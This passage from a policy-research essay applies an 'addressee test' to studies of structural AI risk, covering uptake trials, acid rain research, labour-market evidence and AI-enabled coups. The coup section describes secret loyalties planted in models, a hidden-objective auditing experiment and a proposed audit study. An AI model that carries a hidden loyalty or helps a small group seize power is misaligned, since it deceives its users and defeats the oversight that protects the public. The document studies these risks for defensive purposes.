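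The best predictor of adoption was whether the city already sent a similar letter before the trial. Cities adopted 14 of the 21 changes to existing letters and only 6 of the 52 new letters. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia. A city has to send next year's parking notice anyway, and it can use the new wording there. It didn't have to resend a letter created specially for a trial, and cities that didn't adopt such a letter usually sent nothing.

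DellaVigna and colleagues also surveyed cities that had found a positive effect but had not adopted the letter. Staff responsible for 25 of these trials said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority. They rated money among their least important concerns. In the benefits agency example, researchers might therefore ask the head which form or budget line would change after each result, and who would change it. If nobody has to revise that form or budget next year, her promise to act is less reliable.

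These figures don't show that involving users is pointless, because all 73 trials involved them and there is no comparison group. The 27 per cent might have been 5 per cent if academics had designed the letters alone. The process DellaVigna and colleagues describe also doesn't include asking a city to commit in advance to a choice for each result, which is the part of the addressee test meant to make the result matter.

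### How people read results

An addressee who intends to follow the evidence may still misread it. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) surveyed 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or practitioners such as aid agency staff. Participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw the results of new studies, and then estimated again. In the main part of the experiment, these results were hypothetical.

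Vivalt and Coville measured how much weight, *k*, each person gave to the new result:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (result − old estimate)

Suppose an official expects an increase of 3 percentage points and *k* is 0.5. A study that finds 5 points should raise her estimate to 4, and one that finds 1 point should lower it to 2. The weight *k* should depend on how precise the study is, not on whether the news is good. But participants gave more weight to good news, and they paid too little attention to confidence intervals, which indicate how precise a result is.

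Together, these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than the evidence warranted, and to be too sure of it. Researchers were not significantly less biased than policymakers. But policymakers started out expecting larger effects, and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes.

Hjort and colleagues tested for the same preference for good news in a separate experiment with Brazilian officials and found little sign of it. They used real findings about early childhood programmes, so the difference in results may come from the hypothetical data, the participants or the subject. About a quarter of their participants didn't change their estimates.

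If Vivalt and Coville are right, an addressee's promise to drop a favoured policy after a bad result is less reliable than her promise to expand it after a good one. Researchers can reduce the other bias. Participants responded more sensibly to precision when they saw the sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval, so a table of invented results should probably include the number of cases behind each one.

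### Starting from legislators' priorities

Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, gave the user more say over the subject. Their method, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, asks the staff of members of the US Congress what they are already working on, then arranges for them to meet researchers who study it. In a pilot with ten offices, staff made 79 separate requests for evidence about children and young people, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*.

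In the main trial, the team randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to receive this help or not. The offices that received it introduced 23 per cent more bills that referred to research evidence, according to Penn State's *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence*. In Issues in Science and Technology's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, Crowley and Scott add that these offices did not introduce more bills on children and families overall. The value the offices placed on using evidence to understand problems (conceptual use) rose by 7 per cent.

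Because Crowley's team assigned the offices at random, the help probably caused the change in wording, but wording is a weak measure of influence. A legislator who has decided to fund a drug-treatment programme can add "evidence-based" to the bill without altering what it pays for. Crowley and Scott note that behavioural health bills that cited scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law as those that didn't. This could be because experienced legislators are both more likely to write such bills and better at passing them.

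More recent trials have mostly tested ways of presenting or delivering research. In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) varied whether material on childhood adversity included economic evidence and local figures, and measured whether state legislators engaged with it. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) tested a way of sending research to state legislators and measured whether they used research in public discussion. Engaging with material and using research in public discussion both come well before a decision.

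### Delivering a finding and choosing the question

Researchers can help an addressee by presenting findings in a form she can use, or by letting her decisions determine what they study. The two are easy to confuse. The addressee test is about choosing what to study, but almost all the evidence from random assignment is about presenting findings.

| Study | Who chose the subject | What the researchers assigned at random |
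|---|---|---|
| Hjort and colleagues | Researchers | Which mayors they invited to hear the findings |
| DellaVigna and colleagues | Cities and researchers together | Which residents received the new letter |
| Crowley and colleagues | Congressional offices | Which offices received help from researchers |
| Purtle and colleagues | Researchers | Which version of the material legislators received |

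The trial in Congress comes closest to testing this, because the offices that received help also chose the subject. But the help came as a package that included meetings and the attention of a friendly expert, so we can't tell how much choosing the subject contributed. The researchers also mostly brought existing knowledge, and none of the offices had a new study designed around a decision it was about to make.

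If delivery matters more than the choice of question, a funder can let researchers choose their own questions and pay someone to bring the results to officials afterwards. But if the question matters more, a well-presented brief can't make up for a study that measured the wrong thing.

### Supply and demand for science

In 2007 the science policy scholars Daniel Sarewitz and Roger Pielke Jr. described this as a problem of supply and demand, where supply is the knowledge researchers produce and demand is what people need to know to pursue their aims. For any body of research, they asked whether it produces relevant information and whether the intended users could benefit from it. Relevant research may still go unused because users lack the skill, money or authority to act on it. In other cases users are ready to act, but researchers are studying something else.

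Elizabeth McNie reviewed the literature on this problem in the same year. She concluded that useful information has to be relevant to the user's problem, scientifically credible, and legitimate, meaning that people believe its producers treated the different interests fairly. A funder that rewards only credibility may therefore get a lot of excellent work that nobody can use.

The comparison with a market has limits. People often don't know what to demand until a scientist tells them what she could find out, and Sarewitz and Pielke accept that supply and demand shape each other. Demand also depends on who gets asked. The head of the benefits agency can tell researchers what she needs for her budget, while a family that has lost its housing benefit may need to know how to challenge that decision. A study designed only for the agency head could ignore the family and still pass the addressee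 test.

### Acid rain

The best-known American example of a mismatch between supply and demand is the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP). Congress set it up in 1980 to spend ten years finding out what caused acid rain, how much damage it did, and what the government could do about it. The main cause was sulphur dioxide from coal-burning power stations. Congress was the obvious addressee, because it could require those stations to cut their emissions.

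It spent more than $500 million and produced a great deal of respected science, which showed that the damage was real but less widespread than many people had feared. About 4 per cent of the lakes in the regions it surveyed were acidic, rising to about 14 per cent in the Adirondack mountains of New York. Its scientists found little evidence that acid rain was killing American forests, apart from red spruce at high altitude.

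Congress acted before the final report came out. President George H. W. Bush proposed a law in mid-1989 and signed it in November 1990. It required annual sulphur dioxide emissions to fall 10 million tons below their 1980 level and let power companies trade emission permits. In 1991, NAPAP published its integrated assessment, which was meant to bring the science and the policy options together.

Timing was only part of the problem. For most of the 1980s members of Congress argued about how large the cut should be, which states would pay for it, and whether power stations should have to install expensive equipment or could switch to cleaner coal, a choice that affected thousands of mining jobs. NAPAP put most of its effort into atmospheric chemistry and the effects on lakes, forests and crops, and much less into the costs and benefits of the options. In 1991 Edward Rubin, Lester Lave and Granger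 Morgan used NAPAP as a warning to people planning climate research, arguing that good science had failed to give policymakers the information they needed in time.

An earlier deadline might not have changed the law much. Bills to cut emissions by roughly 10 million tons had been before Congress since the early 1980s. The Reagan administration opposed them, saying the country needed more research first, and NAPAP's existence gave it a reason to wait. The deadlock ended after the political leadership changed. Bush had promised action during his campaign, and in 1989 George Mitchell of Maine, who supported controls, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader. A completed assessment in 1988 might have gone to people who had already made up their minds.

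The programme also has a better defence than its critics usually allow. It released findings throughout the decade, including the first results of its lake survey in the mid-1980s, and its scientists briefed officials well before the final report. The 1990 law also relies on NAPAP's work. It defines a power station's 1985 emission rate as the figure in NAPAP's emissions inventory, and for some stations the number of permits they received depended on that figure. This was a very direct instrumental use of the research, although it drew on the inventory rather than on the assessment that was supposed to guide Congress.

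Congress evidently still saw some value in the programme, because the same law kept it going. The law also gave NAPAP narrower questions, such as how far acid deposition would have to fall to prevent ecological harm. These are easier to connect to a decision, since Congress could tighten the limit if the first cuts proved too small.

Research matched more closely to demand could still have missed the law's largest benefit. In 2005 Lauraine Chestnut and David Mills estimated that by 2010 the law would bring annual benefits of about $122 billion, at a cost of about $3 billion. Most of the benefit came from people living longer because they breathed in fewer fine particles, and only a small part came from lakes and forests. The strongest evidence on those particles appeared after 1990. Researchers who had asked members of Congress in 1980 which findings would change their votes would probably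 have heard about fish, trees and miners.

### The missing experiment

The evidence supports the fairly modest claim that officials sometimes act on research that someone brings to them, and are much more likely to adopt a change that fits into something they already do. NAPAP shows that a large programme with a clear addressee can still fail to inform the decision it was meant for. None of these studies shows that an addressee's decision depends more on the result when the question was chosen with her.

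An experiment could test this. Researchers would recruit agencies that each had a decision to make within a year and randomly assign them to two groups. In the first, the researchers would choose a question from the agency's published plans, as they might now. In the second, they would show the person in charge invented results, ask what she would decide given each one, and choose a question on which her answers differed. Both groups would get studies of similar cost and quality, presented in the same way, so that only the choice of question varied.

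For some agencies in the second group, no question would pass. The researchers would still have to follow those agencies and include them in the comparison, because leaving them out would make the second group look better simply by removing its most stubborn members.

The right outcome to measure is how much more often agencies adopt a policy after a good result than after a bad one. A higher overall adoption rate wouldn't be enough evidence, because agencies that had helped to choose the question might become attached to the policy and adopt it whatever the study found. In the American cities, adoption was about 5 percentage points more common after good results than after others. Even if choosing the question with the addressee raised that gap to 30 points, a very large improvement, researchers would need about 400 studies to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, assuming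 half the studies had good results.

That is more than five times the number of trials that DellaVigna and colleagues could follow up from five years of work, which helps explain why the experiment hasn't been done. It would be cheaper to run with schools or clinics, which make many similar choices and often already have the necessary data. But the results might not apply to a legislature that passes one acid rain law in a generation.

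## When the test improves structural AI risk research

Even without such an experiment, one can try the addressee test on real research questions and see whether it improves them. Three lines of work on structural AI risks are close to decisions that people are already making: indicators of gradual disempowerment, the employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI, and the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power. The bills, laws and company commitments in these cases are real and are described as of early October 2026. The redesigned studies are suggestions, and the addressees' responses are guesses that only the addressees could confirm.

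### Indicators of gradual disempowerment

In his 2025 list of projects, Douglas calls for research on how to measure gradual disempowerment. He asks which features of the world are indicators of it, how to measure and forecast them, and how to combine them into a representative set. He also asks how to make them understandable to groups such as governments, and how to act on them sensibly. He says this is the project he most wishes he could do himself, and that "the more ideas for possible indicators, the better".

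His last two questions are close to the addressee test, but a team that works through the list in order may never reach them. It could spend its whole grant on 40 indicators and publish them as a dashboard. The test reverses the order, so the team first looks for someone who would act when an indicator crosses a threshold.

An indicator describes current conditions. It becomes a trigger when a rule requires a particular body to take a particular action once the figure reaches a set level. Osmonbekov (2026) describes an American example in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. In August 2026 three members of the House of Representatives, Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee, introduced a bill to tax large AI companies. The companies would pay a share of the value of their tokens (the small units of data that AI models process) or a share of their revenue from AI services, whichever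 was larger. The rates would start at 2 per cent for tokens and 3 per cent for revenue while unemployment was at or below 5 per cent, and would rise automatically with unemployment. The money would create jobs in areas such as construction and child care.

Other proposals work in a similar way. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once* reports that OpenAI has suggested safety nets that expand when AI disruption passes a preset threshold. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* lists a project to design "livelihood insurance" that would respond to broad changes in an occupation.

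Under the House bill, Congress would decide in advance how to respond to unemployment, when it wrote the schedule of rates, so nobody would have to read a report on unemployment and then decide what to do. The addressees for research on the indicator are therefore the bill's drafters, who need it before unemployment rises.

Unemployment has some advantages as a trigger because the government already publishes it every month and an AI company can't easily change it. If a tax were instead based on the share of a company's decisions that come from AI, the company could cut its bill by paying someone to click "approve" on each one. Douglas has this kind of problem in mind when he asks how to avoid "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

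But the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work. If AI replaced a million people and half of them stopped looking, the rate would leave out that half. It would also rise in a recession that had nothing to do with AI. That would be a problem if the aim is to charge AI companies for the harm they cause, though it might not be if the aim is to pay for jobs whenever people need them.

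The sponsors could instead use the employment rate, the share of working-age adults who have a job. This suggests a narrower question for researchers.

| | Question |
|---|---|
| **Before** | Which features of the world indicate that people are losing influence? |
| **After** | Would the employment rate have signalled past job losses more reliably than the unemployment rate? |

Researchers could answer the second question with existing data. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2013 that competition from Chinese imports had raised unemployment in exposed parts of the United States and pushed people out of the labour force. A team could apply both the unemployment rate and the employment rate to those places and see when each would have raised the tax. If the employment rate showed losses that the unemployment rate did not, the sponsors would have a reason to switch to it. If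 it mostly rose and fell with the number of students and pensioners, they should keep the unemployment rate or use the employment rate only for people aged 25 to 54.

The sponsors control the wording of their bill, though not whether it passes. If it has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse. Sponsors who are still in office will then have to introduce a new version, which they can change as they like. A team that started now could report in time.

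The narrower question leaves out most of what worries Kulveit and colleagues, including culture and the state. Even within the economy, people can keep their jobs but lose influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone, and that what those teams produce may not align with human values. The humans in those teams would still count as employed.

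*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes a related criticism, that many proposed measures don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. Programmers who let AI write all their code may be losing control of their work, or they may be getting much more of what they want. One remedy it suggests is to test whether people who are supposed to check an AI's decisions are rubber-stamping them, by sending them some they ought to reject.

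This would work well at the benefits agency. The head could slip some refusals she knows to be wrong into her officials' files. She would decide beforehand that if they missed more than a fifth, officials would have to decide each case before seeing the software's recommendation. A comment under the post points out that oversight can also fail because an institution is slow to correct a mistake or afraid of liability. So she should count how many refusals her officials reverse, as well as how many they notice.

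The agency's figure is a trigger because one person has promised to act on it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment needs a formal framework that defines it clearly, even for research on military systems alone. Such a framework may be essential for measuring disempowerment across a society, but the head of the agency can find out whether her staff read the files without one.

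Douglas adds that governments may eventually have reasons to want less human influence, a problem that better measurement can't remove. Such a government would be a bad addressee for a warning. An automatic trigger helps a little, because a legislature that still depends on its citizens can commit its successors to act. The successors could repeal the trigger, but they would have to do so in public. Douglas thinks red tape against gradual disempowerment is "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term".

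### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The House bill would not address the best-known evidence that AI may be affecting jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the American payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of their work a large language model could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

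Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, so an unemployment trigger could miss the change. The gap was widest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these patterns and do not claim that AI caused them.

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) suggest that remote work is a better explanation. Firms hire beginners partly as an investment, because beginners take up their seniors' time at first and become more valuable as they learn. When people work from home, beginners are harder to supervise and may learn more slowly, so the investment pays less. The occupations that went remote after the pandemic are also largely the ones exposed to AI. Financial analysts, for example, can work from home and hand much of their work to a chatbot,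 but carpenters can't do either.

They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they analyzed exposure to AI and to remote work separately, a difference of two standard deviations between occupations in either one predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms and regions that actually offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

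Other research supports this. The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earned less, and that exposure to AI had no consistent negative effect, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026).

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their estimates by adjusting for other differences between occupations. The figures below compare growth in young people's employment between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

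| What the estimate adjusts for | Difference in growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| Remote work, degrees and interest rates | −8 points (not statistically significant) |

Remote work explains little of the gap in these data, and education explains about half. The education result is ambiguous. Graduates may have suffered from something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. But AI is also good at the sort of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect.

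Brynjolfsson and colleagues then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with the payroll data, and still found that exposure to AI predicted a fall in junior hiring. They think the disagreement comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and job advertisements. The two teams also define junior workers differently, one by age and the other by position and work history.

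The timing doesn't settle the question either. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that when ChatGPT appeared, the junior share of new hires in all four countries was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to pandemic-based explanations by noting that the gap kept growing until mid-2026. But workers stay in the 22-to-25 age group for four years, so if firms cut junior hiring once, in 2022, and kept it at the lower level, the number of workers in that group would keep falling until about 2026 as those hired earlier aged out. If the gap is still widening in 2028, it will be much harder to attribute to a single shift to remote work.

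Suppose a labour ministry can either pay firms to train beginners in person or retrain young people for jobs that AI affects less. The two programmes cost the same, and the benefits below are invented.

| Main cause | Benefit of in-person training | Benefit of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | 60 | 10 |
| AI | 10 | 50 |

If both causes are equally likely, training has an expected benefit of 35 and retraining 30, so the ministry should choose training. If it could learn the cause first, the expected benefit would rise to 55, so knowing the cause is worth up to 20. Another study that found a gap of 23 per cent instead of 19 might raise every figure in the table by a fifth, but training would still have the higher expected benefit, so that study would not help the ministry choose.

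However, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations was only 2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. A ministry might do nothing about a 2-point gap, so it could be worth finding out whether the gap is that small nationally. Measuring it again in the same payroll records would not show this.

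In the United States, the addressee could be the Secretary of Labor. The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act lets the Secretary fund trials of employment and training schemes. A request for a new scheme would normally go into the department's budget proposal in the summer or early autumn. The president is due to send the budget for the 2029 fiscal year to Congress in February 2028, so results would have to arrive by about August 2027.

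The original question was how far young people's employment had fallen behind. The redesigned study would examine where firms had stopped hiring beginners by comparing the same occupations in firms that do and don't use AI, and in firms that do and don't work remotely.

| Where junior hiring fell most | What the secretary might propose |
|---|---|
| In remote firms, whether or not they use AI | Support for in-person training |
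| In firms that use AI, even if staff work in the office | Retraining for less exposed jobs |
| Only in firms that are remote and use AI | A trial of both schemes |

This comparison would be hard to do well because firms that adopt AI differ in other ways from those that don't. For example, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that remote firms were more likely to adopt it. A trial that offered training money to randomly chosen firms would give a more reliable answer about that scheme. The comparison could also become unnecessary if there is a third option that works whichever cause is right, such as a subsidy for any firm that hires someone under 26.

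The necessary data are mostly missing. University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* (2026) reports that Lambert and Schindler want much more detailed information on firms' use of AI. Liya Palagashvili, an economist who advised senators in July 2026, suggested linking firms' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages, and recording occupations in the wage data that employers report, in remarks that Senator Banks's office published. Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?* reports that several economists, including four Nobel laureates, have also asked the Labor Department for better data.

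Congress may be about to collect the wrong figures on AI's effect on jobs. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* reports six bills on the subject in the year to March 2026 and doubts whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. One of them, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would improve the tracking of layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. But in the payroll data the gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, while young workers left or lost their jobs at a lower rate than before. Congress could therefore see no problem even in a perfect count of layoffs, since it would leave out graduates whom nobody hires. The bill's four sponsors could add a measure of junior hiring. Like the sponsors of the token tax, they will have to reintroduce their bill in 2027 if it hasn't passed.

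Employers can act now. Lambert and Schindler advise them to redesign hybrid work around training and mentoring, and argue against ordering everyone back to the office. A personnel director who controls the office timetable could try the redesign with half the new recruits and compare how quickly the two groups learn.

### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, deals with a more sudden loss of power. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The report describes how a few people, or even one, could take over a country. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model, so that it appears to serve its users but helps one person seize power. A small group could also keep the most capable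 systems to itself and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers.

An earlier list, Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), asked researchers to work out when AI becomes powerful enough to need strong government oversight, and what skills auditors would need to check a company's claims. The later report by Davidson and colleagues turned such ideas into recommendations. It advises AI developers to make rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties. It advises governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

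These recommendations have identifiable readers, which is unusual for work on structural risk. It is harder to tell whether anyone acted on them. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to avoid becoming dependent on a single AI supplier. That instruction resembles the last recommendation, but the office issued it 12 days before the report came out, and the office's concerns were cost and competition.

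In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, under which they should not help anyone seize illegitimate power. The company reasons that coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and that an AI can refuse as a soldier might. This closely matches the report's argument, but Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about soldiers and officials, and the idea is much older than either paper. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* gives another possible example, Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave organisations access to its Mythos model for defensive purposes. Helping defenders find weaknesses before attackers do could make a coup harder. But Anthropic's stated purpose was to protect the world's computer systems, so this too is weak evidence that the report influenced anyone. The public record does not show whether it did, and a company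 could have changed its security rules privately.

Addressing a recommendation to a company is also different from addressing a study to it. The recommendation "Audit your systems for secret loyalties" gives the company an action to take but no result that would change its mind. The company may agree and still not know whether an audit would find anything or how much access the auditors would need, which are questions researchers could answer.

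| | Question |
|---|---|
| **Before** | How could a small group use AI to seize power? |
| **After** | How much access do auditors need to find a secret loyalty that someone has planted in a model? |

In a related experiment in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could only talk to the model, without examining its internal workings or training data. Four teams and one model are far too few to set a standard by, and the hidden objective was to please a scoring system, which is quite different from loyalty to a would-be dictator.

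A larger study could plant different loyalties in some models and none in others, then give auditors different levels of access. If auditors who could only talk to the models found one in ten of the planted loyalties, and those who also saw the training data found eight in ten, a company that wanted a serious audit should grant the extra access. If the figures were four and five in ten, the company might reasonably keep its data private. If auditors often reported loyalties that didn't exist, the company would need a better auditing method first.

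The study has several possible addressees.

| Addressee | Relevant power | Choice | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | They control access to their models | What outside evaluators may examine | Before the evaluators agree their terms |
| California's legislators | They can amend the state's law on advanced AI | Whether to require independent audits | Late February 2027, the usual deadline for new bills |
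| The European Commission's AI Office | It can inspect general-purpose models, demand changes and seek fines | Whether to investigate a model for hidden loyalties | None fixed |
| US and Chinese negotiators | They set the agenda for their governments' talks on AI | Whether to discuss methods of verification | The next exchange, due by November 2026 |

The companies are the most promising addressees. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Both companies now have to decide what the evaluators will see, and it will be harder to ask for more access once they have signed contracts. But because the commitments are voluntary, a company could narrow the evaluators' role after a result that made its own audits look weak. Researchers should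 ask each company what access it would grant in that case.

California's 2025 law makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and describe how they use outside evaluators, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. It doesn't require an independent audit. Legislators removed an audit requirement from the bill before passing it, which suggests they have thought about this choice and could reconsider. A study of how often auditors succeed would be more useful to them than another argument that audits are important.

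The AI Office has greater powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn. To use these powers against a secret loyalty, it would probably have to treat the loyalty as a systemic risk. The rules exclude systems that are only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a general plans a coup with an army's own robots, the AI Office is the wrong addressee, and a defence ministry or parliamentary committee would have to act.

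The talks between the United States and China are the weakest candidate. The US government announced them in September 2026, and there is hardly time to finish a new study before the next exchange in November. Existing research on how countries could check each other's AI development might still help the negotiators. Neither government is likely to let the other inspect its models for secret loyalties, so a study for them should start with something they might both accept, such as how to tell a real AI incident from a false report of one.

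A detailed account of which loyalties escaped detection in the audit study would help someone who wanted to plant one. The researchers could give companies and regulators the full results and publish only the detection rates. They should also warn that loyalties planted for the study may be easier to find than real ones, because a conspirator would have more time and a stronger reason to hide one well.

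### What the improved projects have in common

In all three cases, the test replaced a question about the size of a danger with one about the difference between two options. The question of how much influence people have lost became one about which figure should trigger a tax increase. The question of how many jobs are missing became a choice between training and retraining, and the question of how likely a coup is became one about access for auditors. The new questions are narrower, and people could not learn from the answers how worried to be.

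In these cases, someone was also going to write something regardless of the research. The sponsors of the House bill will need a new text in January, the Labor Department prepares a budget every year, and the AI companies have promised to give evaluators access. Likewise, the American cities that DellaVigna and colleagues studied mostly adopted changes to letters they already sent. A researcher looking for an addressee may do better to search for documents that are due to be written or revised than for powerful people.

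Each addressee controls only part of the problem. California can't regulate the Chinese army, and the Secretary of Labor can't decide how much AI a bank uses. Researchers could design a useful study of one part of a structural risk without first finding a body with authority over all of it. But this leaves gaps between the parts, and most of the harm from a structural risk may occur in those gaps.

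The redesigned studies also depend on earlier work that had no obvious addressee. Nobody would be arguing over the cause of the employment gap if Brynjolfsson and colleagues had not measured it, and auditors would have no reason to look for secret loyalties if no one had thought of the possibility.

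## When the test rejects research that should be done

A funder who applied the addressee test strictly might have stopped the earlier work on which those redesigned studies depend. The argument for being strict is short:

1. Research meant to reduce a risk is worth doing only if some result would change some choice.
2. If a result would change a choice, the researchers can name the choice and the person who will make it before they begin.
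3. So a funder should drop any study for which the researchers can't name both.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to fund a study without an addressee has to reject one of them.

### Does every useful study change a choice?

The first premise covers only research meant to reduce a risk. A historian may study how the merchants of Venice lost their hold on the state just because she is curious, and nobody needs to act on what she finds. But if a funder wants to make people safer, somebody has to do something differently because of the research, or the danger will be as great as before.

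Dafoe seems to offer a counterexample, since he thinks most of the value of AI governance research comes from something other than its written answers. A student might spend two years studying export controls and find nothing new. Her results would change no one's choices, but she might later change a minister's by giving good advice based on what she learned during the study.

Even so, Dafoe's asset-decision model ends with somebody making an important decision, perhaps a general, a chief executive, an activist or a head of state. Research supplies assets that help that person decide well. These include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also competent advisers and a shared perception of the risks. The first premise therefore still holds if it refers to the whole study rather than just its results, and if "some choice" includes choices that nobody can yet foresee.

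This makes the second premise much less plausible. A funder can reasonably expect researchers to name a choice such as whether to change the benefits agency's rule by 1 December, but not the advice that a student will give to an unknown minister in ten years' time. A funder who reads "choice" broadly in the first premise and narrowly in the second has changed the word's meaning partway through the argument. If the meaning stays broad, the argument depends on whether researchers can foresee who will use their work, and in at least four kinds of case they often can't.

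### When no addressee exists yet

In 1913 H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and their effects on international politics. According to Dafoe, this helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others foresee that the world would need to control such weapons jointly to avoid a catastrophic arms race. Wells could not have named Szilard as his addressee, because Szilard was then a 15-year-old in Budapest. Twenty years later, Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might release atomic energy. He patented the idea and had the British Admiralty keep the patent secret, later recalling that he wanted secrecy because he had read Wells.

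Wells's novel was no use as a plan, because the atomic bombs he imagined went on exploding for weeks and he could not have known who would be negotiating when real ones arrived. Dafoe emphasises how much the 1945-46 attempt at international control depended on particulars such as Soviet and American bargaining over Eastern Europe, espionage, public opinion and the rules of the new United Nations.

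The effort to put nuclear weapons under international control also depended on a few individuals. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, proposed an international authority to own or run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. Dafoe thinks it would not have existed without the technical brilliance of people such as Robert Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, almost stopped it. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, distorted the plan and argued for it poorly. Groves had also encouraged American leaders to believe that only they would have the bomb for a long time, but the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

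In 1945, President Truman would have been an excellent addressee for a study of how soon the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb. The test would rightly have favoured that study over another novel, but in 1913 there was no such study to favour.

If funders wait until an addressee appears, as a defender of the test might still recommend, negotiators may need an answer before anyone has had time to learn the subject. That risk remains even if, as Dafoe himself predicts, any plan for the international control of AI drawn up many years in advance is "almost guaranteed to fail". The consultants who drafted the Acheson–Lilienthal Report had only about two months, and they could finish in time because some of them already understood the physics and the industry.

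The same thing can happen in less prominent areas of policy. The US Federal Communications Commission had no authority to auction radio licences until Congress granted it in 1993. The commission held its first auction within a year, using a design by economists who specialised in game theory. They could not have built that theory in a year, but researchers had been developing it since the 1940s.

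Researchers can sometimes address a study to an official whose job nobody holds yet. A team working on ways to detect hidden data centres can write for a future treaty's inspectors, because their main choices are fairly predictable. If the team can't say what options the future official would be choosing between, its addressee is as vague as "policymakers".

Wells and game theory are also famous because they turned out to matter. Many other novelists wrote about weapons that nobody ever built. And Wells didn't need a research grant, since he was writing a book to sell.

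### When nobody has thought of the options

A study can also lack an addressee because its purpose is to find new options. The formulas for the value of information can't assign a value to an option that nobody has thought of. Some such searches can still pass the addressee test. The head of the benefits agency might say that she would adopt any rule that prevented most wrong refusals at half the cost of full sign-off. She would then act differently depending on whether researchers found one. She doesn't need to know the rule in advance, as long as she would recognise a good one.

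This reply is harder to apply to the most ambitious project on Douglas's list, a theory of how wholes and parts align. Douglas wants to know how a civilisation can serve the people in it when each shapes the other. He thinks giving individuals more power over institutions is not enough, because institutions influence what people want, and people can vote against their own long-term interests. A healthy democracy has laws, elections and citizens who want to keep them.

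He hopes for something like an extension of game theory. Ordinary game theory starts with a fixed set of players, each with its own goals. The new theory would let researchers treat a country as one agent, or as a collection of parties, firms and families that are agents too, and explain how the goals at one level arise from those at another. One of his tests for it is whether it could explain formally why the US Constitution does not lead to the centralisation of power. (Some Americans would dispute that it doesn't.)

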